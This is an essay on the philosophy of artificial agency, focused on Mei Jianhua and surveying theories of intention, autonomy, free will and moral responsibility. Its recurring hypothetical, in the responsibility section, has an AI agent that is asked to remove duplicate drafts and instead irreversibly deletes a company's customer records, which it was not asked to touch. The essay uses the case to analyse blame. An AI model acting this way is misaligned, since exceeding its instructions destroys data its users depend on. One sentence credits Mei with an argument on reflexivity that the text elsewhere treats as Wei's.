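# Mei Jianhua on whether AI systems can be genuine agents

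## Mei Jianhua and his work on artificial intelligence

Artificial agency is the capacity of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to act. Software companies sell programs they call agents. A user hands over a task, such as booking a trip, and the program searches, compares prices, fills in forms and pays. Philosophers disagree about whether such a program acts in the same sense as a person booking a trip, or only behaves as if it did. Those who think it acts usually point to how flexibly it pursues a goal. Their opponents reply that a flexible machine may still lack consciousness or goals of its own.

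Mei Jianhua (梅剑华, born 1980) is a professor of philosophy at Shanxi University in northern China who works on the philosophy of mind, the philosophy of AI and experimental philosophy. In *对话哲学学者梅剑华* (2026), an interview with the newspaper Beijing News (新京报), he discussed what AI can simulate and what people gain or lose by using it, but not whether an AI system acts. Public descriptions of his research, and of a lecture on AI he gave in 2025, name his topics but do not state his position on agency. He does not commit to an answer in any of these sources, although several of his remarks concern issues that any answer would have to address.

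### The terms of the dispute

An agent is something that acts, rather than merely being moved or triggered. A woman who gets up and shuts a door is an agent, but the wind that slams it shut is not. Agency is this capacity to act, and the dispute is over how much it requires. A thermostat does more than the wind, since it registers the temperature and switches on the heating, but most people would hesitate to say that it acts.

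A subject is a being with a conscious point of view, such as a dog that feels pain from a thorn in its paw. Some philosophers hold that only a subject can be an agent. Others can point to companies, which sign and break contracts even though people don't generally think a company has feelings beyond those of its staff. Anyone who accepts that example can consider a computer program an agent without first settling whether it is conscious.

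Intentionality is the property of being about something, rather than of being done on purpose. The belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather. A shopping list is about groceries too, but only because somebody wrote it and reads it that way. One long-standing objection to machine minds is that a computer's symbols, like the list, have only the meaning their users give them.

An intention is a commitment to doing something, and it guides planning and action. Someone who intends to catch an early train sets an alarm and turns down an invitation for the night before, which they might not do if they would merely like to catch it. Every intention is about the thing to be done, but most states that are about something are not intentions. A program could therefore represent train timetables accurately without being committed to catching a train.

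"Autonomy" has two meanings, and arguments about AI often switch between them. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without step-by-step human control, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it steers round a sofa. In philosophy, autonomy means governing oneself by ends or reasons of one's own. A lawyer who leaves a well-paid job because she has come to think it pointless is autonomous in this sense, but the vacuum cleaner is not, because other people decided what it is for. Evidence that an AI system can work alone for hours or days shows that it is autonomous in the engineering sense, but showing that it is autonomous in the philosophical sense requires a further argument.

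A moral agent is an agent that can be held to moral demands and blamed for breaking them. An adult who pushes a child off a swing is a moral agent, but a two-year-old who does the same thing on purpose is too young to blame. So proving that an AI system acts would not show that it could be blamed. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it.

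### Training, research and teaching

Mei earned his doctorate in analytic and comparative philosophy at Peking University. He also works on metaphysics and pre-Qin philosophy (Chinese thought from the centuries before 221 BC), according to *Jianhua Mei*, a profile the Berggruen Institute published when he was a fellow of its China Center. His main concern is how to understand consciousness, causality, the self and reality in the context of contemporary science. The institute does not attribute a thesis on these topics to him, but they all bear on agency.

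Causality is perhaps the least obvious case. Anyone who says that the woman acts and the wind does not has to explain which causes make the difference. On a widely held account, a bodily movement is an action when the agent's own beliefs and desires, or her intentions, cause it in the right way. A twitch has other causes. The outputs of an AI system also have causes inside the system, so on this account the dispute is about whether any of those causes is a belief or an intention. Consciousness is relevant to whether an agent must be a subject. The self is relevant to autonomy in the philosophers' sense, because ends of one's own presuppose somebody who has them.

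For his fellowship in 2022 and 2023, Mei planned to develop a metaphysical basis for virtual reality, drawing on Eastern and Western metaphysics and on the technology itself. Metaphysicians of virtual reality ask what kind of thing a virtual object or event is. If one player hands another a coin in a virtual world, for example, one view is that she has really given something away by digital means, and another is that both players have taken part in a fiction. The dispute over AI is similar in that one side sees action in an unfamiliar medium, while the other sees only the appearance of action. But the dispute over virtual reality is about the world in which a person acts, and nobody doubts that she is an agent, whereas the dispute over AI is about whether the system itself is an agent. A philosopher could therefore accept that virtual objects are real and still deny that AI systems are agents.

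On 28 March 2025 Mei led an evening seminar at Renmin University in Beijing for students and scholars of philosophy, politics and economics. The announcement, Renmin University of China's *Rethinking the Relationship between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2025), has the subtitle "From the Turing Test to Deepseek". In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose language models had drawn worldwide attention two months before the seminar. The subtitle spans the field's history and also raises the problem of "as if", since a machine that passes Turing's test has conversed as a person would. Some philosophers think that nothing more could reasonably be asked of it, while others think the test leaves out whatever makes a speaker more than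 a good imitation. The announcement doesn't summarise Mei's argument, so the seminar is evidence that he is interested in this history but doesn't show which view he holds.

Renmin University of China introduced Mei as editor-in-chief of *Cognitive Science*, a bilingual journal distinct from the long-established American journal of the same name. The Berggruen Institute credits him with sponsoring a publication called *Human Cognition*. Both descriptions probably refer to the *Journal of Human Cognition*, an open-access journal of philosophy and the cognitive sciences that appears twice a year. A Chinese directory entry, 万维's *《认知科学(英文)》(Journal of Human Cognition)期刊简介* (2026), gives the journal's Chinese title as "Cognitive Science (English)" and links to a Shanxi University page for its sponsor. The matching titles and university make the identification likely, but a masthead naming Mei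 would be stronger evidence.

The same journal has published a paper on machine minds that could be mistaken for Mei's work. It is by Jianhua Xie of Taiyuan Normal University, a different philosopher who shares Mei's given name and works in the same province. In *On the Moral Status of Artificial Cognition to Natural Cognition*, Xie (2024) argued that the moral status of an artificial mind depends on the level of consciousness it has reached. Moral status concerns how others ought to treat a being, which is a separate question from whether that being can itself be blamed. An editor's decision to publish the paper would not show that the editor agreed with it.

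### What he said about AI in 2026

The Beijing News interview took place after Mei presented his latest philosophical thinking on AI at the Fangtang Forum, a public event that an institute of Tsinghua University organises in Beijing. The forum's 2026 meeting opened on 22 June. Its theme was philosophical answers to the key questions about AI's next step, as 巩 (2026) reported for a Chinese-language news site in *2026方塘论坛在京举行 探讨AI时代的关键哲学问题*. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, debated with the anthropologist Xiang Biao, and separate sessions covered AI and knowledge, AI ethics, the value of human beings after work, and the future of the humanities. The news report does not mention Mei's talk. Mei's interviewers steered the conversation instead towards how people come to know themselves, and AI came up through examples.

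Mei made his most general statement about the technology to 新京报, in reply to a question about children who grow up in digital surroundings and have less and less bodily experience of the world. He said that AI can in theory simulate anything imaginable, but that in practice the effect depends on the person. Simulation will help someone with a rich experience of ordinary life, but may limit someone without it. He thought that a virtual world might help an autistic child build some initial confidence, and that other children need protection from a virtual world that narrows their lives.

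If AI can simulate anything imaginable, as the first half of that answer suggests, it can simulate an agent, but it does not follow that it would be one. A flight simulator reproduces a landing in great detail without landing anything. In other cases simulating something seems to be enough for doing it, since a machine that simulates adding two numbers has added them. A central question in the dispute is whether acting is more like landing or more like adding, and Mei's remark is compatible with both. He was talking about simulated surroundings for human beings and their effects on the people in them.

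Later in the conversation, Mei described how his elder brother, who had advanced lung cancer, used AI to look up new treatments and ways to claim back his medical costs. Whenever a doctor proposed a plan, his brother discussed it with Doubao, a chatbot made by the Chinese company ByteDance, and he became something of an expert himself. Mei added that in this sense his brother had come to know better who he was through AI. In this story the man makes the decisions and the chatbot is a means by which he learns. Mei stressed how much his brother relied on himself, refusing company and travelling to Beijing alone for treatment by strength of will. The story describes one good use of AI, but it doesn't show that AI systems are only ever tools, because a human adviser can also be a means to self-knowledge and still be an agent.

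Mei also argued that young people now know so much about the future and plan for it so thoroughly that their power to act grows weaker. He blamed an apparent excess of choice and the wish to control the future fully. When he was a student, by contrast, someone who failed the entrance examination for graduate school simply tried again the next year. His observation counts against the view that agency is only a matter of planning, since that view implies that better planners are stronger agents. But the observation concerns human motivation, and an AI system that plans a task and then carries it out does not have the problem he describes.

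Mei also said that expressing an idea and putting it into practice are often two different things. He was objecting to the habit of sorting thinkers under "isms", which he dislikes when others do it to him. He preferred to judge people by whether they respect others, can accept being contradicted and keep their own lives in order. To use this contrast against AI, a sceptic would have to add the premise that language models produce words but have no conduct, which Mei did not supply. That argument is weaker than it would have been a few years ago, because AI systems now also run programs and make purchases.

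A third contrast comes closer to what separates a subject from a mechanism. Mei said that many things happen to a person, but only some become experience in the full sense and part of who that person is. His example was his childhood in the mountains of Hubei, where electricity arrived when he was eight and the nearest town was five or six hours away on foot. He thought people from such places form stronger ties because reaching one another takes effort. A philosopher who made this kind of experience a condition of agency would have a reason to deny agency to present AI systems, which have had no childhood and made no such journeys. Mei, however, presented the contrast as a truth about how human lives differ and named no conditions for agency.

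### Experimental philosophy as a way into the question

Experimental philosophy, one of Mei's fields, offers a method for approaching the dispute. Philosophers often argue from intuitions, the immediate judgments people make about a described case. Experimental philosophers collect these judgments systematically instead of trusting their own. Mei told 新京报 that the approach is close to cultural and social psychology. He said that much philosophy depends on intuitions, which may vary with sex, culture and occupation, whereas the Western tradition grew out of the judgments of a narrow elite with few women in it. He also mentioned research in which brain regions associated with emotion were active while people made seemingly rational judgments.

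Free will and moral responsibility, both closely related to agency, are established subjects in this field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy* describes how researchers in the field test one another's findings by changing the materials, the methods or the groups of people they study. For example, after the philosopher Eddy Nahmias and colleagues published influential work on ordinary judgments about free will, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe reported results in 2007 on judgments of moral responsibility that complicated the earlier findings. Researchers could study artificial agency in the same way. They could describe the same harmful act to several groups, attribute it to a person for some and to a program for others, and ask each group whether anyone did it on purpose. They could also vary how conscious the program appears, to test whether people treat consciousness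 as a requirement for acting.

Such a study would show what people count as an action, but how much that tells us about whether a program really acts depends on what sort of question that is. In the interview, Mei distinguished ethical theories, which can start from an intuition such as that killing is wrong, from scientific claims, which have to pass an experimental test whatever the person judging them thinks. If "agent" names a role that people assign to one another, their judgments are a large part of the evidence. But if it names a kind of system with a certain inner organisation, most people could be wrong about it, as they once were in thinking that whales were fish.

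## Intentions, goals and autonomy in machines

Mei is not known to have said, in any text or recorded talk, whether a machine can have intentions, goals or autonomy. The nearest thing to a statement is a biographical note in the programme of a conference at Peking University in April 2025, AI & Humanity Lab's *Workshop on Philosophy and AI* (2025). According to the note, Mei proposes a "self-based physicalist worldview" and a pluralistic approach to explaining consciousness. A physicalist, who holds that everything that exists is physical, cannot argue that machines are unable to act because they lack the immaterial souls that people have. A physicalist could still think that acting requires living tissue, or a kind of self that no machine has. It is unclear from the note what "self-based" adds to physicalism.

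Mei attended the workshop but did not give a talk. In one session Herman Cappelen of the University of Hong Kong presented *Going Whole Hog*, a philosophical defence of AI cognition, and Lu Qiaoying of Peking University responded with "AI Intention Is Unobservable". Her title points to a difficulty for everyone in the debate, which is that people can observe what a machine does but have to infer whether it intended to do it.

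### What an intention does

Software designers took their idea of intention from philosophers. Hao (2024), in *信念－愿望－意图逻辑的哲学基础*, explained it by contrast with belief. Someone who finds a door open will drop the belief that it is locked, but someone who intends it to be locked will lock it. Hao added that agents with limited resources usually make partial plans, and that their intentions shape further planning, partly by narrowing the options worth considering. For example, a program that has decided to move a company's records to a new database can ignore changes that would work only with the old one.

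Programmers can build all of this. If an intention is whatever performs this function, then a program with something that performs it has intentions. Sceptics reply that the program only behaves as if it had intentions, and a colleague of Mei's also uses the phrase "as if".

### Agents that are not subjects

Wei Yidong teaches philosophy at Shanxi University, as Mei does, but his view is not evidence of Mei's. In *Agency and Intentionality for Artificial Agents*, Wei (2024) counts physical systems, animals, people and even the reactive agents of chemistry as agents. He holds that an agent must act but need not be conscious. A subject must be conscious, and he reserves that word for human beings, which would exclude even conscious animals.

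Wei argues that artificial agents must have some kind of intentionality because they pursue tasks. He calls it "as if intention" because it does not rest on life or biological consciousness, and he contrasts the "real" intentionality of people with the "false" intentionality of machines. But he also says that people and intelligent robots both have intentionality, in the sense that their states are about something, and that intentionality therefore does not separate human intelligence from AI.

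Whether these claims conflict depends on what "false" means. It could mean that machine intentionality is not intentionality at all, as a false friend is not a friend. In that case machines have none, and intentionality does separate them from people after all. It could also mean that machine intentionality does the same job on a different basis, as false teeth do, in which case Wei is consistent. The second reading fits his paper better, because he also claims that any system that represents its surroundings and adapts to them must have agency and intentionality. On that reading, though, "false" only means that consciousness is missing, and Wei needs a separate reason to think it is missing.

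Mei Jianhua writes that AI systems lack reflexivity, by which he means knowing who one is, while people have it. In this sense, he writes, an artificial agent has no consciousness, however intelligent it appears.

This argument relies too heavily on reflexivity. If knowing who one is only requires accurate information about oneself, some machines already have it. A warehouse robot tracks its own position and battery level, and a coding agent (a program that writes and tests software) can record which changes it made and which a human colleague made. If it requires conscious self-awareness, machines may well lack it, but then reflexivity presupposes consciousness, so its absence cannot be independent evidence that consciousness is absent. Wei offers no test to settle the matter. Newborns are also a problem for his argument, since they can presumably feel pain long before they know who they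 are.

Wei could reply by drawing on the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. A man writing "yes" on a form does not need to read the word to know what he is writing. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney ground the ability to act intentionally in this "practical knowledge". Researchers could look for something like it in a coding agent by asking the agent why it deleted a file, then investigating whether the internal states that led to the deletion also shaped the answer. If the agent merely read its log and composed a plausible explanation, it would know its action only as an outsider does.

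This version of reflexivity does not assume consciousness, but Wei would have to give up part of his conclusion, because a machine might pass the test and knowing what one is doing is less than knowing who one is. He could also draw on Jiang (2019), who argued in *A Conceptual Analysis of the Distinction between Artificial Intelligence and Self-Consciousness* that philosophers should ask how AI differs from self-consciousness rather than whether AI has it. If the two are distinct, greater intelligence does not by itself show that a machine has self-knowledge or that it lacks it.

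More recently, in *人工智能发展如何抉择* (2025), Wei placed a "quasi-mind" form of AI between machines without minds and machines with them. If intentionality must be either real or false, it is hard to say which kind such a system would have.

Even if reflexivity worked as Wei intends, it would only separate subjects from other agents. An AI system that does not know who it is would still act. Tian Haiping of Beijing Normal University is more sceptical, arguing in *The Moral Prospects Between Humans and AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents lack subjecthood and therefore never get beyond being tools. But something can be useful to people and still act, as a sheepdog does. Tian's defenders could answer that the sheepdog is conscious, but they would then have to explain why acting requires consciousness.

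### Agency by degrees

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) proposed in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that agency varies along five dimensions, so a system can have much of it in one respect and little in another.

Goal-directedness is the most basic of them. In the minimal sense, a system has a goal if it aims for some state in many kinds of situation and maintains that state against disturbance. Attributing the goal must also help people predict, understand or control what the system does. Dung thinks that all living things meet this standard, even bacteria, but that a pocket calculator does not, because it does not keep seeking any state. At a higher level, a system represents how valuable an outcome is and which actions would bring it about. Psychologists test for this by teaching a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food unattractive. A rat that promptly stops pressing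 was working for the food, while one that continues was following a habit.

For Dung, autonomy begins when a system starts to act without an outside prompt. A highly autonomous system also learns enough to develop goals that its designer did not give it. His scale therefore runs from near the engineers' meaning of autonomy towards the philosophers' meaning. He defines efficacy as the power to affect the world without someone else carrying out the work. Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long period, but he counts this as planning only if the system has learned that one step is useful for a later one.

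Dung calls the fifth dimension "intentionality", but he means acting for reasons, which is much narrower than being about something. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. The beliefs need not be exactly like human ones, but they must be separate enough from the system's motives to combine with different motives, and the system must adjust them to new evidence. He leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways of acting for reasons.

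On this account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. In many pairs, therefore, neither system has more agency than the other. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, far exceeds a video-game character in planning and in acting for reasons. But Dung thinks she lacks efficacy, while the character has a little of it within the game.

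None of Dung's five dimensions of agency requires consciousness by definition. He separates agency from consciousness partly because consciousness is so hard to investigate that a theory of agency built on it would be equally hard to apply. He accepts that some forms of agency may turn out to need conscious experience.

A sceptic such as Tian could say that Dung has only measured how closely machines resemble agents. Dung does assume that artificial agents are conceptually possible. He defends this assumption as useful, because a theory that excluded machines from the start could not describe the differences between them that matter to research and ethics. That is a good reason to use his scale, but it does not prove that a machine with a high score really acts. The sceptic, however, must still explain what such a machine would lack.

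Another objection is that the scale treats agency as purely a property of an individual system, an assumption that Timaite and Castelle reject in *Agents without Agency*. When a coding agent repairs a program, people have usually chosen the task, supplied the tools and written some of the tests. Dung can answer that autonomy and efficacy already take account of how far a system depends on others. But a low autonomy score doesn't show who contributed what to a joint piece of work.

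### Behaviour and what produces it

Hong Yu Wong, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, argues in *Interrogating artificial agency* that AI researchers too readily call their systems agents. He points out that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines the field as the study of agents that perceive their surroundings and perform actions, but doesn't defend the premise that such systems act. He finds this odd because many of the same researchers are cautious about saying that machines understand anything.

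Behaviour is anything a system does, and only some of it is action. Philosophers usually ask which parts of a person's behaviour are actions. A person acts when she raises her hand to greet a friend, but not when a magnetic pulse to her brain makes the hand rise. In asking this, philosophers assume that the person can act. Wong argues that this ability is in doubt for machines, so philosophers have to settle whether a machine can act before they sort its outputs into actions and mere events.

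Researchers could reply that "agent" is a technical term, like "work" in physics, and that a textbook may define its terms as it likes. This is a fair defence of the textbook, but researchers who adopt it give up any claim to have shown that AI systems act in the ordinary sense, and they cannot later cite the word "agent" as evidence that the systems do.

Wong describes two ways to investigate whether a system is an agent. One is to examine its internal organisation, as a physiologist would, and the other is to observe its behaviour, as a field biologist would. Looking only at the inside risks excluding unfamiliar kinds of agent because they are not built like people. On some biological theories, for example, an agent's goals are its own because they help to keep it alive, which would exclude any machine that is not at least lifelike. Looking only at behaviour risks including things that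 are not agents. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people readily see agency even in simple geometric shapes moving on a screen.

Conversation is also an unreliable guide. In one experiment that Wong cites, people judged the language model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, and real people 67% of the time. He thinks strong behavioural evidence should be given some weight, but that people would stop calling a system an agent if they found nothing inside it that could plausibly support the label. Some earlier chatbots, for example, did well in such tests because their programmers had included tricks to fool the judges.

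People recognise one another as agents without looking inside anyone's head, so requiring it for machines might seem unfair. Wong's defenders can reply that people may assume other people work much as they do, but nobody can assume this about a language model. His position is weaker on another point, because he does not say which internal organisation would be enough for agency. He offers a method of inquiry and deliberately leaves room for agents quite unlike any people have met.

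### A thermostat, a chess program and a coding agent

The differences are easier to see by comparing an ordinary thermostat, a chess program, and a coding agent that works for hours to make a slow piece of software run faster. Most of the verdicts below come from applying the philosophers' definitions to cases the philosophers did not decide themselves.

| Machine | Wei | Dung | Wong |
|---|---|---|---|
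| Thermostat | Agent, not a subject | Borderline | Probably not an agent |
| Chess program | Agent, not a subject | Agent with a narrow profile | Undecided |
| Coding agent | Agent, not a subject | Agent with a broader profile | Undecided, with stronger evidence from behaviour |

On Wei's terms, all three machines are physical systems directed at a task, and in his view none of them knows who it is. This makes his account easy to apply, but it also means that the word "agent" does not distinguish a thermostat from a machine that can rewrite software.

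The thermostat is a difficult case for Dung's account. It maintains a temperature against disturbance, which is half of what he requires for having a goal, but people can predict its behavior well from its wiring and purpose without attributing a goal to it. If it has no goal, it also has none of the other dimensions of agency, because he thinks they all presuppose one. If it does have a goal, it ranks above the chess program on efficacy, since it controls the heating in a real room while the program only moves pieces on a virtual board. Wong uses the thermostat to explain the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing beliefs and desires to a device is useful only when knowing its purpose isn't enough to make sense of it, as it is for a thermostat.

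Dung, following Dennett, accepts that it can help to think of a chess program as wanting to capture the queen. Its score on planning depends on its history. A program meets his condition for planning if it has learned by playing which positions lead to later success, but not if its programmers wrote in all that knowledge. Two programs could therefore play the same moves and differ in agency.

The coding agent does better on most of Dung's dimensions. It edits files itself, runs tests, and tries another approach when something breaks. Its autonomy is less clear. Dung denied autonomy to ChatGPT because it starts only when prompted, and a coding agent also waits for its task, although it may then make hundreds of decisions unaided. An employee often waits for instructions too, but she accepts her employer's goals because they serve her own, such as supporting a family. The coding agent has no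 obvious equivalent to these goals of her own.

Machines of this kind have improved quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR reported in March 2025 that the best models had a time horizon of about an hour and that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. It has lengthened considerably since then. The time horizon does not measure how long the machine runs. A thermostat runs for years, so running time would tell us little about agency.

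Longer time horizons raise a system's score for planning on Dung's account, because long software tasks usually require many decisions that depend on one another. They also weaken one of Wong's reasons for doubt. He noted that ChatGPT was fluent in conversation but did poorly on puzzles that test abstract reasoning, whereas in people and higher animals a general ability rests on more specific ones. His evidence came from models of 2024 and earlier, and newer models complete long tasks in which weak reasoning would soon show. Wong would still object to treating a time horizon as a measure of agency, because he doubts that so-called agency benchmarks measure anything beyond success at tasks that people normally describe in the language of action.

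A longer time horizon could not change Wei's verdict, since he already counts the coding agent as an agent and denies that it is a subject, however intelligent it seems. It also would not show whether the coding agent acts for reasons in Dung's sense. The agent may write that it chose one repair because another would have slowed the program down, and it may revise that explanation when a test fails. To find out whether these considerations actually guided its choice, researchers would still have to examine the model's internal states as well as its finished work.

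## Moral agency and responsibility for what machines do

Mei has made no known statement about moral agency in machines or who is responsible for the harm they do, so the arguments here come from other scholars. A program that acts may be no more blameworthy than a two-year-old. The program could score highly on all five of Dung's dimensions of agency without understanding why it is wrong to destroy someone else's property.

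After an accident, people may also want to settle who caused the injury and who has to answer for it, as well as who is to blame. When a guard dog bites a postman, the dog causes the injury, but few people think it deserves moral blame, and its owner has to pay. With human adults, the same person usually fits all three descriptions. A man who punches a postman causes the injury, deserves the blame and has to answer for it. People can therefore easily conclude that a machine is at fault just because it did something.

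Suppose an office manager tells an AI agent to tidy a company's shared files by removing duplicate drafts. The agent removes them, but it also deletes a folder of customer records that nobody has opened for three years. It notes in its log that this will free up space. The manager had not asked it to touch those records, and the company has no other copy.

The agent's command deleted the records, so the agent was a cause of the loss. But the manager gave a loose instruction, the IT department gave the agent access to every folder, the developer let it delete files without asking for confirmation, and nobody made a backup. These were also causes, so knowing what the agent did doesn't settle whether any of these people is to blame.

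Whether the agent itself deserves blame is harder to settle. Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, recount a scale that the philosopher James Moor proposed in 2006. The lowest level covers machines whose use has ethical effects. Higher levels cover machines that follow built-in rules against clearly unethical behaviour, or that can even reason about moral questions. Only a "full ethical agent", with self-awareness, free will and comprehension, could bear responsibility by itself. A file agent that weighed customers' privacy against the company's need for their records would rank high on this scale, but below a full ethical agent.

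Other philosophers use "moral agent" more loosely. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that an interactive, autonomous and adaptable system can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. The file agent could be a moral agent in their sense, and people could monitor and correct it as a source of harm, but it would not necessarily deserve blame.

### Resentment and shared demands

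In 1962 the British philosopher P. F. Strawson set out an influential theory of blame based on what he called reactive attitudes. These are feelings such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and forgiveness, which respond to the good or ill will that people show one another. If you thought a colleague had thrown away your notes out of spite, you would resent it, but the resentment would fade if you learned that somebody had mislabelled the box, even though the notes are still lost. Strawson thought that holding people responsible was part of this practice and did not need a theory to justify it. *Strawson's take on responsibility applied to AI* proposes the same approach to machines.

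In *Do Artificial Agents Have Free Will?* (2021), Nan Xing, a philosopher at Peking University, used the theory to develop a concept of "practical freedom". Nan acknowledged that mainstream philosophical views and most people's intuitions rule out free will in machines, but argued that artificial agents can meet two important conditions of practical freedom. Their behaviour can be unpredictable, and they can have conflicting goals. The file agent plausibly meets both, since the manager did not foresee what it would delete and it had to balance freeing up space against keeping information somebody might need.

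The remaining condition is shared recognition of expectations and demands, which Nan thinks artificial agents face very serious difficulty in meeting. A human clerk who had deleted the records would understand the manager's anger as a complaint against him. He might accept it, or protest that she should have given clearer instructions, which would be a demand on her in return. The agent can produce an apology or a protest in the same words, but it is hard to say what would make either more than text that suits the occasion.

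Ho (2020), in *反思機器人的道德擬人主義*, also drew on Strawson and argued that robots cannot take part in interpersonal relationships because they lack personhood. Ho concluded that robots should face tighter limits than people on paternalism (overriding someone's wishes for their own good). A friend who throws out your hoarded papers can at least appeal to the friendship as an excuse, but if Ho is right, an AI agent that deletes your files for your own good cannot.

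The most serious problem for Nan is that people's practices of blame can change for reasons that seem to have little to do with freedom. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能决策的道德缺失效应及其机制*, reviewed evidence that people condemn immoral decisions by AI less than those by humans, and feel less outrage and less desire to punish. They attributed this mainly to people seeing less agency and less capacity for experience in AI, and reported that making AI seem more human strengthens these reactions. If freedom depended on such reactions, a developer could make the file agent freer by making it seem more human.

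Nan can reply that the recognition has to be shared, so people's feelings alone are not enough. But Nan then needs to explain what it would mean for a machine to take part in that recognition. If it requires conscious understanding, Nan is back in the dispute about consciousness. If it only requires behaving appropriately when people complain, future agents may be able to do it.

### Choice as the best explanation

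Strawson did not rest everything on feelings. In later work, as De Mesel shows in *Taking the Straight Path*, he accepted that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, made a similar ability one of three conditions for free will:

- **Intentional agency:** the system can act in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
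- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has different courses of action that it could take.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and similar states are what make the difference to its actions.

List treats these conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient for free will, perhaps with some fine-tuning. To find out whether a system meets them, he asks whether people have good explanatory reasons to view it as an agent that chooses and controls its actions. Economists, for example, explain a purchase by assuming that the shopper had options, compared them and picked one. If the best explanation of an AI system's behaviour has the same form, List would count the system as having free will.

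An obvious objection is that a computer running a deterministic program can only ever do one thing. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. The exact state of every circuit may determine what happens next, but many different circuit states fit the same description of the agent's goals and information, so that description can leave several actions open. List argues that the possibilities relevant to free will are those at the level of goals and information, in people as well as in machines.

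He disagrees with Nan about unpredictability. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink in restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he thinks the choice is still his. This seems right. An agent that reliably refused to delete customer records would be easier to predict than the one in the example, and it is hard to see why that would make it less free.

His account also offers a way to investigate the deletion. A goal is the difference-making cause only if the agent would not have deleted the records without it, and would still have deleted them with it in similar circumstances. Investigators cannot wipe a human clerk's memory and put him back in the same situation, but they can run a software agent repeatedly on copies of the files. If the agent deletes the folder whenever it tries to free up space, however they word the instruction, that is evidence of causal control. If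 it does so only when the folder's name contains an unusual character, the goal explains much less.

Wang Wei's *Knowledgeable Ignorance* seems to reach the opposite verdict on the second result. Drawing on Aristotle's account of ignorance and blame, Wang argues that a large model should bear moral responsibility for "non-robust" ignorance, but not for innate or general ignorance. In machine learning, a system is robust if small changes to its input do not disrupt its output. An agent that usually recognises customer records but misses them in an oddly named folder would therefore be responsible on Wang's view, whereas List would have less reason to say that it controlled what it did. List's answer is more convincing here, because a failure that depends on a stray character looks like a defect, and it is more natural to blame the developer for that.

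List's view also has a weakness. He denies free will to a thermostat and a chess computer because simpler, mechanical explanations work just as well for them. He would grant it to systems too complex for such explanations to be practical. But what is practical depends on the investigators. If researchers found a simple mechanical explanation for everything the file agent did, the agent would seem to lose its free will without changing. List can reply that a good explanation in terms of choice is only evidence of free will, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. In that case, the researchers would have discovered that the agent never had free will, and today's verdicts on complex systems are provisional.

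Gholami and Hosseini (2026) object in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* that List's framework is structurally ambiguous and gives too much weight to functional autonomy. The objection is not decisive, because List does not infer blame directly from free will. He holds that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral cognition, which animals arguably lack even though they make choices. He also denies that free will requires consciousness. The file agent could therefore have chosen to delete the records without experiencing the choice, and still not deserve blame.

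### Punishing a machine

Suppose tax investigators had been looking for the customer records, so that deleting them could be a crime. Ye Liangfang, a law professor at Zhejiang University, argued in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* (2019) that AI can never be a proper subject of criminal responsibility. Ye noted that both sides in the Chinese debate treat a machine that carries out a programmed crime as a tool of its programmer or user. They disagree about harmful acts outside its program, and the unrequested deletion might be one.

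Ye's argument has three parts. The first is that AI performs well only in single domains, because it lacks common sense and can copy old knowledge but not discover new knowledge. The second is that an offender must be able to control what he does, which takes free will and therefore consciousness. Ye held that engineers cannot install consciousness in a machine and that it cannot arise there by itself, because human consciousness develops as a person grows up. The third is that machines lack the emotions punishment relies on. Punishment is supposed to deter people by making crime more painful than pleasant, but a machine does not enjoy crime or fear a court order to delete its data, rewrite its program or destroy the whole system.

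Supporters of criminal liability for AI point out that courts have already punished defendants without human minds. In 1522, for example, a church court at Autun in France tried rats for eating the barley crop. Ye regarded such trials as a farce, because the animals could not connect the trial with what they had done. Companies are a better precedent, since they have no feelings but can still be guilty of crimes. Ye answered that a company acts through the knowledge and will of real people, and that a fine falls on its shareholders, who then have a reason to run it better. A machine that does something nobody told it to do is not acting through any person's will.

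The first part of the argument is out of date, because general-purpose models now hold conversations, write software and work through a company's files. The second part is also weak. Ye stressed that scientists know very little about how consciousness arises. That is a reason to doubt that present machines are conscious, but it cannot show that no machine ever will be. Ye added that a driverless car has no will of its own because it does not move until a person starts it. List replies to arguments of this kind that a hibernating animal is also inactive for long periods and is still an agent when it wakes.

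The point about emotion is more convincing. The developer could retrain the file agent so that it stopped deleting records, but that would be a repair rather than a punishment. It wouldn't require proof of guilt, and it would make just as much sense to retrain every other copy of the program, including copies that had never deleted anything. Destroying an expensive agent could hurt its owner, much as a fine hurts shareholders, but a court that wants to influence the owner can fine the owner directly.

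### Who should answer

If the machine cannot be at fault, there may be nobody to blame for what it does, a problem known as a responsibility gap. In a lecture abstract that Bauer (2026) posted in *Talk*, the philosopher Markus Kneer traced the idea to Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2004 and 2007 that self-learning systems can create such gaps. A developer may be unable to foresee what such a system will learn to do, and a user may be unable to control it, so it can seem unfair to blame either of them.

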